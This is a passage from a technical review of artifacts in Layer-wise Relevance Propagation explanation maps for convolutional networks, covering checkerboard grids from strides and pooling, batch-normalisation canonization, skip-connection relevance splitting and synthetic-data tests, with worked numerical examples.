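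*Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) shows that, to avoid checkerboard artifacts at a stride of 2, a kernel must be the result of applying a 2×2 block of equal weights to some other filter. In one dimension, the weights 1, 2, 1 meet this condition, but 1, 1, 1 don't. With 1, 2, 1, a pixel in two windows collects 1 + 1 and a pixel in one window collects 2, which compensates for the unequal coverage. Kinoshita and Kiya got a checkerboard when they sent a constant signal backwards through the second layer of a small strided network.

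### Two ways through max pooling

Max pooling over separate 2×2 blocks also covers every input once. The pattern it leaves depends on how LRP divides relevance within a block. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) describes winner-take-all, which gives all the relevance to the largest input, as the commonly used rule. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) notes that backpropagation treats max pooling the same way. Findings about gradients at these layers are therefore informative about LRP too.

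Suppose a block has activations of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and a relevance of 1. Winner-take-all gives the first input 1 and the others nothing. If the second activation rises by 0.02, all the relevance moves to it, although the block's output changes by only 0.01. A split in proportion to the activations gives 0.254, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.246, and the same rise barely changes them. Montavon and colleagues prefer the proportional split because it is continuous.

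Winner-take-all leaves one dot per block. In textured areas the winner's position varies, so the dots look scattered. Where brightness rises steadily towards one corner, the same position can win in every block, and the dots form a regular grid. A perfectly even area also gives a grid if the software breaks ties by picking the first input. Nyiri and Gibaru avoid this by sharing the relevance among all tied inputs. Each channel has its own winners, so summing the channels fills some of the gaps.

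The proportional split replaces the dots with small, nearly uniform squares. Their edges always fall at the same positions, so a faint grid can remain. After VGG-16's five pooling layers, one position corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, although the convolutions in between blur its edges.

Winner-take-all suits tiny changes in the image, because only the winning input then affects the output. But if that input were removed, the output would fall only from 1.00 to 0.99, so giving it all the relevance greatly exaggerates its importance. The proportional split is the better choice when smoothness matters more. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) uses it to smooth the rough maps of RectGrad, a gradient method that discards signals below a threshold.

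In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how pooling affects gradients. They split each gradient map into waves, from broad to fine, and fitted a straight line to the waves' strength against their fineness. A slope near zero means the map contains a lot of fine detail, such as a checkerboard.

In ResNet50, the gradient had no strong pattern near the output, but checkerboards emerged after the downsampling steps. An untrained ResNet50 behaved similarly, so the cause is the architecture rather than training. Switching to average pooling weakened the pattern, but in this network the switch replaced the strided convolutions along with the max pooling, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

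VGG-16 shows the effect of pooling more clearly because it has no strided convolutions. Fine detail in the gradient increased sharply at each max-pooling layer, while the other layers tended to smooth the gradient. The increases were smaller with average pooling. Max pooling with a stride of 1 also added less fine detail than max pooling with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride to 4 made little further difference.

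Muzellec and colleagues then removed all frequencies in the gradient above a cut-off, which they tuned for each network and method. For gradient × input on ResNet50, this raised their faithfulness score from 0.20 to 0.26. Filtering the gradient before multiplying by the pixel values also worked better than filtering the finished map. The same filter would work for LRP-0 in a ReLU network, where LRP-0 and gradient × input give the same result. However, the filter removes real fine detail along with the grid.

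### Shortcuts in ResNets

A ResNet consists of blocks that add the outputs of two branches. The main branch has two or three convolutions. The other branch, the shortcut, usually passes the block's input on unchanged. When a block halves the width and height of its grid, the shortcut has to do so too, typically through a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2, which uses only one position in four.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that the three skipped positions get no gradient through such a layer. To illustrate this, they reconstructed an image from the activations of an untrained ResNet34, adjusting the pixels step by step along the gradient. The reconstruction was noisier than one from an untrained ResNet34 that shrank its grids by bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring values.

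No choice of ε, α, β or γ can fill these gaps, because a 1×1 window contains only one position, and that position receives all the relevance that comes down the shortcut. The main branch may reach the skipped positions, so the strength of the grid depends on how much relevance goes through each branch.

Nyiri and Gibaru found this problem in R-LRP, their variant without small denominators. They attribute it to the upsampling in the strided shortcut and to the addition of two branches whose values differ greatly in size. Their picture of the artifacts comes from R-LRP rather than a standard rule. But they point to similar artifacts in maps that Jung, Han and Choi published in 2021 with another LRP variant, and attribute those mostly to the upsampling.

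The branches differ in size because R-LRP doesn't conserve relevance, and the main branch has more layers in which the total can change. Nyiri and Gibaru's remedy is to rescale each branch before adding them. They multiply its values at the block's input by

(branch total at the block's output) / (branch total at the block's input)

so that the branch ends with the same total it started with.

For example, suppose both branches start with a total of 1 for a group of four positions. The main branch delivers only 0.01, spread evenly, while the shortcut delivers 1 to a single position. The sums are 1.0025 at that position and 0.0025 at the other three, a ratio of 401. After rescaling, the main branch gives each position 0.25, so the sums are 1.25 and 0.25, a ratio of 5. The grid is far weaker but remains, because the shortcut still reaches only one position in four.

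The rescaling also divides by a branch's total relevance, which can be close to zero if positive and negative relevance cancel. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge that this is the one place where R-LRP may still divide by a small value. Standard rules that conserve relevance within each branch don't need the rescaling, but they still have to split relevance between the branches. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) addresses this separate problem.

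### Three remedies for strided convolutions

Herdt et al. (2024) compared three ways to remove the checkerboard. They left the first strided convolution unchanged because they computed their maps at hidden layers above it.

The surrogate method replaces each of the other strided convolutions with two 3×3 convolutions of stride 1, with bilinear downsampling between them. The new layers train for ten epochs to reproduce the output of the layer they replace, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

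The second method changes only the backward pass. It averages the gradient below a strided convolution with copies of that gradient shifted one position sideways, down and diagonally. In the 2×2 example, the values 1, 1, 1 and −1 all become 0.5.

The third method changes the forward pass by running each strided convolution four times on shifted copies of its input and averaging the results. This automatically makes the gradient smooth, but it also changes the network's predictions.

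They measured noise with total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values. The total is 24 for a 4×4 map whose columns alternate between +1 and −1, but only 8 if the left half is +1 and the right half is −1. Before measuring, they subtracted each map's mean and divided by its mean absolute value, so a map could not score better just by being fainter. Total variation doesn't detect grids specifically, because fine texture also raises it and any blur lowers it.

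They also measured deletion and insertion. Deletion is a form of pixel flipping in which a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a higher score is better. The table gives ImageNet classification accuracy, followed by changes in the DeepLIFT maps relative to the original network.

| | Original | Surrogate | Backward pass | Forward pass |
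|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ResNet34 | 73.3% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Accuracy, ResNet50 | 76.2% | 76.1% | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Total variation | – | −10.5% | −13.9% | −17.2% |
| Insertion score | – | +2.1% | +0.8% | −7.0% |
| Deletion score | – | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

Changing the forward pass gave the smoothest maps but lowered ResNet34's accuracy by 20 percentage points. All three methods worsened the deletion score. Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the changed backward pass first, since it needs no training, then training a surrogate if the maps look useful.

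The gradient and integrated gradients gave the same order for total variation. For example, the changed backward pass reduced total variation by 19.5% for the gradient and 12.2% for integrated gradients.

### Which remedies would work for LRP

Herdt and colleagues tested the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, with Grad-CAM as a comparison, but not LRP. No published study appears to have measured grids in maps from the standard LRP rules. The gradient results apply most directly to LRP-0, because multiplying a gradient by the activations doesn't remove a checkerboard. For the αβ and γ rules, the evidence is the geometry of the windows and small examples like the one above.

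Even for LRP-0, it is unclear how visible the grid would be at the pixels. Herdt and colleagues found strong checkerboards in ResNet34's hidden layers but described its DeepLIFT maps at the input as smooth. This fits the calculation for the wide 7×7 layer, which softens a grid coming from the layers above it.

Measuring the grid directly would take little computation. We could sort a map's pixels into four groups, by odd or even row and odd or even column, and average each group over many photographs. Without a grid of period 2, the four averages should be nearly equal. Longer periods would need more groups, up to 32 × 32 for a network that shrinks the image by a factor of 32. Texture affects total variation, but it would average out here because the texture in different photographs doesn't line up with the grid.

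The surrogate method should work with any LRP rule, since its new layers are convolutions and weighted averages. But the map would explain the surrogate rather than the original network. For ResNet34, the two networks' probabilities for the target class differed by about 2.4 percentage points on average. The surrogate also has more layers in which negative relevance can grow under α2β1.

The changed backward pass is harder to transfer, because a neuron's relevance is its activation times its message. Suppose two neighbouring neurons have activations of 2 and 0 and messages of 1 and 0, so their relevances are 2 and 0. Averaging the relevances gives 1 and 1, which conserves the total but assigns relevance to a neuron that contributed nothing. Averaging the messages gives 0.5 and 0.5, which makes the relevances 1 and 0. The inactive neuron stays at zero, but half the relevance is lost.

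*Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) contains an earlier version of this idea. It uses a stride of 1 in the backward pass wherever the forward pass had a larger one, and resizes the layer's input to match. The paper reports that the grid disappears from its heatmaps. The smaller stride also makes the backward pass follow connections that the forward pass never used.

The changed forward pass is almost the same as the fixed smoothing layer that Kinoshita and Kiya proposed in 2020. Convolution is linear, so averaging its outputs for four shifted inputs gives the same result as averaging the inputs first, except at the borders. Both methods therefore amount to taking a 2×2 average before each strided convolution.

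Kinoshita and Kiya, by contrast, trained their networks with the smoothing layer in place. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, test accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. It also rose for two smaller networks. The large loss in ResNet34 probably came from adding the average to a network whose weights had adapted to unsmoothed input.

A smoothing layer also reduces grid patterns in LRP maps. In a uniform area, the averaging step gives each position a quarter of the relevance of each of four neighbouring neurons, one from each type of position in the grid. Relevances of 1, 2, 2 and 4 therefore become 2.25 everywhere, and any other pattern that repeats every two positions is evened out in the same way. Where activations vary, the cancellation is only approximate. The layer has to be present from the start of training, so it doesn't help explain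 a network already trained without it.

### When the network itself has a grid

A grid in a map may show a real flaw in the network rather than an artifact, because a strided network may use some pixels more than others. Odena and colleagues describe the gradient's checkerboard as the network being much more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, "for no good reason".

In the original ResNet-50, both branches of a block that shrinks the grid begin with a 1×1 convolution of stride 2, so both skip the same three quarters of the positions. Changing the activations at those positions would not affect the score, so a map of the block's input should be zero there. Later versions moved the main branch's stride to its 3×3 convolution, which reads every position.

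The flat rule can both create a false grid and hide real differences between pixels. If a layer has the weights 1, 2, 1 in one dimension, every pixel of a uniform image has the same total influence, but the flat rule gives some pixels twice as much relevance as others, so the resulting grid is an artifact. In the 2×2 example, one pixel in four lowers the output, but the flat rule gives every pixel the same relevance.

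B-cos networks provide evidence that grids can come from the network itself and not only from an LRP rule. For any given image, a B-cos network's whole calculation reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels, and the terms of that sum give a map of contributions without an LRP rule. Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues found severe grids in these maps and traced them to aliasing in the strided convolutions (*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, 2025).

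Aliasing happens when a layer samples a pattern too coarsely. If a row of values alternates between 1 and 0, taking every second value gives either all ones or all zeros, depending on where the sampling starts. The next layer then receives the same input from the stripes as it would from a uniform area. This distorts the network's own activations, and the contribution map reproduces the distortion.

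Arya and colleagues therefore changed the networks. One version blurs the values before sampling, and the other, ASAP, removes frequencies too high for the smaller grid to represent. On pneumonia X-rays, the accuracy of their ResNet50 fell from 80.5% to 79.2% with the blur and to 79.9% with ASAP, and the visible grids disappeared.

Their localisation results depend on the measure. One measure scales the map to between 0 and 1, keeps the pixels above 0.5, and divides their overlap with the doctors' boxes by the total area the pixels and boxes cover. This overlap score rose from 4.7% to 10.6% with the blur and 9.6% with ASAP, but the localisation ratio fell from 24.1% to 20.1% with the blur and 21.1% with ASAP. Grids themselves lower the overlap score. If only one pixel in four is bright, the score can't exceed 25%, even when every bright pixel lies inside the box. With ConvNeXt-base, a different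 architecture, both measures improved.

The deletion scores of Herdt and colleagues also suggest that some of the grid is real. They explain the surrogate's scores this way, saying that it may rely on the pixels more evenly than the original network. The changed backward pass gives a cleaner comparison because it does not change the predictions. Its maps were smoother but 16.2% worse at deletion, so the smoothing must have removed some information about what the network used. That information could have been in the grid or in other fine detail that the averaging blurred.

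Changing the image directly would help to show whether the grid comes from the rule or the network. We could add the same small amount to all pixels in odd rows and odd columns, record the change in the score, and repeat this for the other three combinations of odd and even rows and columns. If the score changes equally for all four groups on average but the map gives one group more relevance, the rule has produced the grid. If the score changes most for the group with the most relevance in the map, the grid comes from the network, and smoothing the map would hide it.

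## Equivalent networks with different maps: batch normalisation and skip connections

Two networks can give identical scores for every image and still get different relevance maps, because LRP works layer by layer and the same calculation can be divided into layers in many ways. *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the guide to the LRP software package Zennit, notes that under some rules, two consecutive linear layers get a different map from the single equivalent layer. The gradient doesn't have this problem, because a function's derivative doesn't depend on how the function is implemented.

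Two common places where this happens are batch normalisation and the point where a skip connection rejoins its block.

### One neuron, several sets of shares

Batch normalisation usually sits between a convolution and its ReLU. During training, it standardises each channel's sums with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so this step subtracts one constant and divides by another. In both cases, the layer then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift.

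Suppose a neuron has contributions of +4 and −1 and no bias, so its sum is 3. Batch normalisation with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and no scale or shift gives an output of (3 − 2) / 0.5 = 2. The neuron has a relevance of 2.

The simplest treatment passes the relevance through the normalisation unchanged. LRP-0 then divides it in proportion to the original contributions, and the inputs get 2.67 and −0.67.

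Alternatively, we can merge the normalisation into the weights. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the contributions to +8 and −2, and subtracting the mean becomes a bias of −4. The output is still 2, but LRP now assigns relevance of 8 and −2 to the inputs and −4 to the bias.

Removing the −1 input would raise the output from 2 to 4, which matches its merged share of −2. The merged shares also equal gradient × input, as LRP-0 shares should in a ReLU network. The first answer seems better on conservation, because its shares of 2.67 and −0.67 add up to the output of 2, while the merged shares of the inputs add up to 6.

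In Zennit, a normalisation layer without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient, which here doubles the relevance before it reaches the convolution. Software can also treat the normalisation as a separate linear layer with one input, which contributes +6, and a bias of −4. The table shows the shares of the +4 and −1 inputs, counting the bias as a contribution.

| Treatment of the normalisation | LRP-0 | α1β0 | α2β1 |
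|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged relevance | 2.67, −0.67 | 2, 0 | 4, −2 |
| Ordinary gradient | 5.33, −1.33 | 4, 0 | 8, −4 |
| Separate layer | 8, −2 | 2, 0 | 8, −4 |
| Merged | 8, −2 | 2, 0 | 4, −0.67 |

LRP-0 gives the same result whether the batch normalisation layer is separate or merged, but α2β1 doesn't. After merging, α2β1 divides the negative relevance between the −1 input and the bias of −4, with most of it going to the bias.

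α1β0 looks safer, but only because the learned scale is positive here. With a scale of −1 and a mean of 4, the neuron's output is again 2, but the merged contributions are −8 and +2, with a bias of +8. Passing the relevance through unchanged would still give all of it to the first input, which now lowers the output.

### Why the errors change the whole map

Scaling the finished map would remove these errors if they were the same for every neuron. Under LRP-0 with a learned shift of zero, passing relevance through unchanged multiplies the merged shares by

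1 − μ/z

where μ is the channel's mean and z the neuron's sum. In the example, this is one third. For a sum of 20 and the same mean, it is 0.9. Strong responses therefore come through almost intact, while those just above the mean nearly vanish. The effect resembles that of a large ε, although nobody chose it.

A negative mean causes worse problems. With a mean of −2 and a sum of 0.01, the factor is 201, so dividing by a small sum does inflate the relevance here. If the sum is −1, the neuron is still active after normalisation, but the factor is −1, so every share has the wrong sign.

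Each channel has its own mean, and the sums vary across the image, so the errors differ from place to place. They also multiply from layer to layer. In VGG-16 with batch normalisation, a path with a factor of one third at each of the 13 convolutional layers would come out 1.6 million times too faint relative to a path with a factor of 1 throughout.

*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that some earlier work bypassed normalisation layers in this way. It gets better results on convolutional networks by including these layers, but advises against using LRP on networks that combine normalisation with fully connected layers. Researchers had known since 2019 that several intuitive rules for a separate normalisation layer do poorly on common networks.

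### Merging the layers

Canonization avoids the need for such a rule by removing the normalisation layer. For a convolution followed by batch normalisation, the software first computes a factor for each channel:

s = scale / √(variance + a small constant)

Canonisation merges a batch normalisation layer into the preceding linear or convolutional layer before LRP is applied. For each channel, it multiplies the weights by s, the learned scale divided by the running standard deviation, and replaces the bias b with s(b − μ) + shift, where μ is the running mean. It then deletes the normalisation layer. Zennit makes these changes to compute the map and restores the original network afterwards.

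*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2023) also gives formulas for two layer orders that are harder to handle than the one in VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet.

A convolution can absorb a preceding normalisation into its weights and bias, except where it pads the image with zeros. For example, suppose a 3×3 convolution whose weights are all 1 follows a normalisation with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. In the middle of the image, each of the nine inputs contributes −4 from the subtracted mean, so the merged bias is −36. In a corner, only four inputs come from the image. The other five are zeros that the network adds after normalising, so the bias there should be −16. A standard convolution has only one bias per channel, so it can't represent both.

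DenseNet puts a ReLU between the normalisation and the convolution. Each block passes its output to many later blocks, which normalise it differently, so the normalisation can't be merged into an earlier convolution. Pahde and colleagues instead swap the order of the normalisation and the ReLU. They find the input value t at which the normalised output is zero, and replace the ReLU with a function that raises anything below t to t. With our mean and standard deviation, t is 2. An input of 3 stays at 3 and normalises to 2, while an input of 1 becomes 2 and normalises to 0. Both results are the same as in the original order. The normalisation now comes directly before the convolution and can be merged into it.

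For a negative scale, the new function has to keep inputs below t and replace the rest. The printed formula compares the input with −t instead, which gives the wrong output unless t is zero.

The swap can also create a new artifact. An inactive neuron that used to output 0, and so got no relevance, might now output 2. If the next weight was 1, the merged weight is 2, and the neuron contributes +4 while the bias contributes −4. These cancel, so the score doesn't change, but LRP-0 gives relevance to the +4. If the software then passes relevance through the new function unchanged, as it does for an ordinary ReLU, an input with no influence gets relevance in the map.

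Merging is also awkward in the Relation Network, which answers questions about pictures. Its last normalisation layer applies only to the image, but the next layer takes both the image and the question as input, so the merge must not change the weights applied to the question.

### What canonization changed in practice

Before 2022, the evidence for canonization came from looking at maps. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) confirmed the benefit with measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet18.

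Pahde and colleagues tested four networks on 50 ImageNet classes, with up to 640 images per class. They tested α1β0 in every layer and two composites that use the ε rule in the fully connected layers and either α1β0 or α2β1 in the convolutions. The table shows the composites' results before and after canonization. The faithfulness score comes from a form of pixel flipping with blurred regions, and the next column gives the fraction of relevance inside the object's bounding box. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better.

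| Network, rule in the convolutions | Faithfulness | Relevance in box | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, α1β0 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| VGG-16, α2β1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| ResNet-18, α1β0 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, α2β1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0, α1β0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
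| EfficientNet-B0, α2β1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| DenseNet-121, α1β0 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |
| DenseNet-121, α2β1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.28 |

Canonization improved DenseNet's maps most. Many of the originals highlighted small groups of pixels that didn't reflect what the network used, so canonization made DenseNet's maps slightly less sparse, while most of the other maps became sparser. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, more relevance fell inside the box, but faithfulness hardly changed and the maps became a little more sensitive to small changes.

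On EfficientNet, α2β1 got clearly worse after canonization, going from the best faithfulness of the three methods to the worst. Pahde and colleagues conclude that α2β1 is a poor choice for this network, but the rule alone can't explain a drop that appeared only after canonization.

The maps also tended to depend less on the class after canonization. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the maps' closer focus on the object, which makes maps for different classes more alike.

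One test of the Relation Network used artificial scenes in which the objects that mattered to each question were known. With α1β0 and a special rule for the pixels, the fraction of relevance on those objects rose from 0.75 to 0.83 for simple questions and from 0.79 to 0.86 for complex ones. With α1β0 throughout, it fell from 0.76 to 0.70 for simple questions and from 0.82 to 0.77 for complex ones.

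The study used Zennit, whose guide lists no rule for batch normalisation in the α1β0 composite. Zennit therefore probably used the ordinary gradient at these layers in the uncanonized networks, and the gains might differ with software that passes relevance through these layers unchanged.

Even after canonization, a map can depend on how the network is written. For example, rescaling a neuron's weights in a way that leaves the scores unchanged still alters an ε-rule map.

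### Where a skip connection rejoins its block

A ResNet block adds the output of its main branch to that of its skip connection, so LRP has to divide the relevance R of the sum between them. Suppose the skip connection contributes +3 and the main branch −2, so the sum is 1. The proportional rule then gives 3R to the skip connection and −2R to the main branch.

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki and colleagues use absolute values instead:

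skip share = |skip| / (|skip| + |main|) · R

The main branch gets the rest. In the example, the skip connection gets 0.6R and the main branch gets 0.4R, so the branch that counted against the result is treated as supporting it. The 2015 rule that divided relevance by the absolute size of each contribution has the same flaw.

Otsuki and colleagues argue that when the skip connection passes its input on unchanged, the main branch's output is the change the block makes, and a larger change means a larger contribution. This is reasonable for the size of the effect but leaves out its direction. The ratio rule does keep the shares between 0 and R, whereas under the proportional rule, branches with outputs of +3 and −2.9 would get 30R and −29R.

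The harm from the lost sign depends on the rule used inside the branch. Suppose R is 1 and the main branch's last convolution outputs −2, the sum of contributions of +1 and −3. Addition is linear, so we can also merge it with this convolution and treat the skip connection as one more input.

| At the addition | In the convolution | Skip, +3 | Input +1 | Input −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | LRP-0 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
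| Proportional | α1β0 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Ratio | LRP-0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ratio | α1β0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Merged | α1β0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The proportional rule works with LRP-0, but with α1β0 it assigns a relevance of −2 to an input that raised the score. Zennit's α1β0 composite combines the proportional rule with α1β0 once its ResNet canonizer has made the addition a separate step. The ratio rule gives sensible signs with α1β0 but wrong ones with LRP-0.

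Even with α1β0, the ratio rule can give a positive input to the convolution more relevance when the convolution opposes the skip connection more strongly. If the skip connection contributes +10 and the convolution has contributions of +1 and −3, the +1 input receives 0.17 of the relevance. If the −3 becomes −7, the same input receives 0.38. The merged layer gives it 0.09 in both cases.

### Ratio-based splitting on ImageNet and CUB

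Otsuki and colleagues tested their method on ResNet50 with 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They used α1β0 and passed relevance through batch normalisation unchanged, which is harmless for α1β0 where the learned scale is positive. In their insertion and deletion tests, they set missing pixels to zero. The table includes Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from the last convolutional layer.

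| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | CUB insertion | CUB deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε rule | 9.5% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7% | 12.6% | 50.8% | 5.5% |
| Ratio-based splitting | 56.3% | 1.8% | 59.5% | 1.4% |

The new method had the highest insertion score and the lowest deletion score on both datasets. Otsuki and colleagues treat the difference between the two scores as the main result. On ImageNet, this difference was 54.5 points for the new method, compared with 37.1 for Grad-CAM and 1.1 for the older LRP.

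In the ablations, the ratio rule accounted for little of this gain. When every skip connection received relevance, splitting it evenly at each block gave 51.7 points, and the ratio rule added 2.8. When the researchers sent no relevance through skip connections that leave their input unchanged, even and ratio-based splitting both gave 51.0. The ratio rule also left grid patterns in the maps.

Another run used the ε rule in the later blocks and α1β0 in the rest. The ratio rule can give wrong signs when combined with the ε rule, yet the score rose to 64.4. The insertion and deletion tests evidently don't penalise such errors much.

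### What quantisation hides

A larger gain came from a step after LRP. Otsuki and colleagues divide the range between the map's lowest and highest values into eight equal intervals and give every pixel in an interval the same value. In an ablation, this raised the score from 37.6 to 51.0 points. Without it, that version of the method scored about the same as Grad-CAM. They report no score for the final version without this step.

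If relevance runs from 0 to 1, each interval is 0.125 wide. Pixels with values of 0.001 and 0.12 become equal, while pixels with values of 0.12 and 0.13 fall into different intervals. One extreme pixel can push nearly all the others into the lowest interval. In a map with negative values, the interval around zero can combine weak evidence for the class with weak evidence against it.

The quantised values no longer add up to the output. Otsuki and colleagues confirmed conservation on 100 images, but only for the relevance values before quantisation. Quantisation also creates many ties, so the order in which the test removes pixels depends partly on how the software sorts equal values, and some of the improvement could come from that order.

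### Automatic handling since 2025

Canonization needs code for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines LRP rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and convolution, and applies them to the record PyTorch keeps for computing gradients, without changing the network.

However, this record omits some values that LRP needs. The derivative of a sum doesn't depend on the numbers added, so PyTorch doesn't store them. When the software reaches an addition, it postpones the division and continues towards the input until it finds a stored value. From there it recalculates the missing numbers and completes the postponed steps.

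The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks, including all 339 in ResNet-50, but this coverage doesn't show that the resulting maps are right. The method slightly outperformed Zennit on VGG-16, scoring 1.77 against 1.69 for the area between two pixel-flipping curves. But the standard VGG-16 has neither batch normalisation nor skip connections, so the comparison doesn't test how the method handles them.

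For additions, Lee and Millan Arias also divide relevance by absolute value, which makes the map depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a network adds +3, −2 and +1, and the sum has relevance R. If the network adds +3 and −2 first, the three numbers get 0.3R, 0.2R and 0.5R. If it adds −2 and +1 first, they get 0.75R, 0.17R and 0.08R. The proportional rule gives 1.5R, −R and 0.5R in either order.

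*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits the relevance evenly at skip connections and describes merging normalisation layers as common practice. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) also splits the relevance evenly and calls this rule LRP-0, although LRP-0 would divide it in proportion to the contributions.

Software can also produce the same picture as an even split by accident. If it passes relevance back through an addition as it would a gradient, both branches get a full copy. The total then doubles at each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks and ends up 65,536 times too large, but scaling the map for display removes this factor.

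Merging is not possible for layer normalisation, which newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt use. Layer normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation from the current image, so no fixed set of weights can replace it. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gibaru and Nyiri found that α1β0 lost part of the score while propagating it back to the pixels, whereas a variant of the αβ rule whose weights can differ between neurons conserved the score.

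## Patches and stripes in data with a known answer

One way to find artifacts is to build images in which only one region distinguishes the classes. *Fact or Artifact?* (Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues, 2023) uses images of 100 × 100 pixels with one square on the left and another on the right. The right square always has the value +1, while the left square is +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 2.

They added random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to every image. They also masked vertical regions, leaving a narrow gateway, to imitate land masses in maps of ocean temperature. They trained the networks on 400 images, with a target of +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2.

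For class 1, the researchers used α1β0, which follows only positive contributions. For class 2, they started from the absolute value of the output and followed only negative contributions. This rule is doubtful in a network with hidden layers. A hidden neuron that lowers the output supports class 2, but its negative contributions come from inputs that reduced its activation, and those inputs favour class 1. The published maps of the artificial images all show class 1, so the problem doesn't affect them.

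### Two squares, one of which decides the class

The table shows each square's share of the relevance, averaged over images of class 1. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights during training, which drives small weights to zero. All four networks classified every image correctly.

| Network | Relevance in the two squares | Left square's part of that | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
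| Fully connected, no regularisation | 7% | 48% | 19,205 |
| Fully connected, L1 | 92% | 100% | 19,205 |
| Convolutional, L1 | 40% | 98% | 2,223 |
| Echo state network | 7% | 50% | 301 |

Without regularisation, 93% of the fully connected network's relevance lies outside both squares, where there is only noise. Averaging over many images doesn't remove this relevance, because α1β0 counts noise only when it raises a neuron's sum. For noise between −0.5 and 0.5, setting the negative contributions to zero leaves an average of one eighth of what a pixel of value 1 would contribute through a positive weight of the same size.

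That is small for one pixel, but it adds up over thousands. Suppose each square had 100 pixels, all weights had the same magnitude, and half of them were positive. Ignoring the masked regions, a single neuron would give the squares less than 8% of its relevance. Under LRP-0, the noise in this example would average to zero.

L1 regularisation removes most of the noise by removing the weights that carry it. It therefore changes the network, not just the map.

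The convolutional network's maps show square patches, which Landt-Hayen and colleagues attribute to shared kernel weights. A fully connected network can set the weights for a single background pixel to zero, but a convolutional layer uses the same kernel everywhere, so it can't treat a pixel in the background differently from one in the left square. Later layers can discard a whole window, but if they use it, noise inside the window gets relevance too.

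In the paper's illustration of the method, a 3×3 kernel moves three pixels at a time. The windows tile the image without overlapping, so the patches can appear without the unequal coverage that some strides cause.

### Stripes that turned with the reading direction

An echo state network reads an image as a sequence, for example one column at a time. It has a "reservoir" of randomly connected units with fixed weights, and training fits only the weights from the reservoir to the output. At each step, the reservoir keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its old state and adds λ times its response to the new column and the old state. The paper calls λ the leak rate and writes it as α, which is unrelated to the α of the αβ rule.

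LRP runs through these steps in reverse. Each column takes some of the relevance, and the fraction that remains at column t of T is approximately

exp(−λ(T − t))

With λ = 0.2, all the relevance ended up at the right edge of the map and accuracy fell to chance. This map was accurate, because the network had lost the information about the left square by the time it reached the last column. With λ = 0.05, the network still classified every image correctly, but the left square's relevance had already fallen. The formula gives a column 50 steps earlier only about 8% as much relevance, even if that column contains everything that decides the class.

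A small λ instead leaves much of the relevance for the first column, about 63% with λ = 0.005. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Echo State Networks applied to Earth System Variability*, Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues (2022) had proposed putting a dummy column of ones in front of every image to absorb the leftover relevance. They then cut that column from the map, so the map can leave out most of the score.

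The images contained no stripes, but at λ = 0.005 the maps had horizontal ones, and the brightest area was the gateway through the masked region. When the researchers fed in the images row by row instead, the stripes became vertical and the bright gateway disappeared.

The random input weights explain why the stripes turned. When the network reads columns, it uses the same weights for the top pixel of every column, another set for the second pixel, and so on, so a row with large weights gets more relevance across its whole width. When the network reads rows, each column of the image has its own weights. Averaging over images doesn't remove the stripes because the weights stay the same, but the stripes differ slightly between training runs.

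The gateway was bright because its columns spread their relevance over few pixels. If two columns each receive a relevance of 1, the average per pixel is 0.01 in a column with 100 valid pixels and 0.1 in a column with 10.

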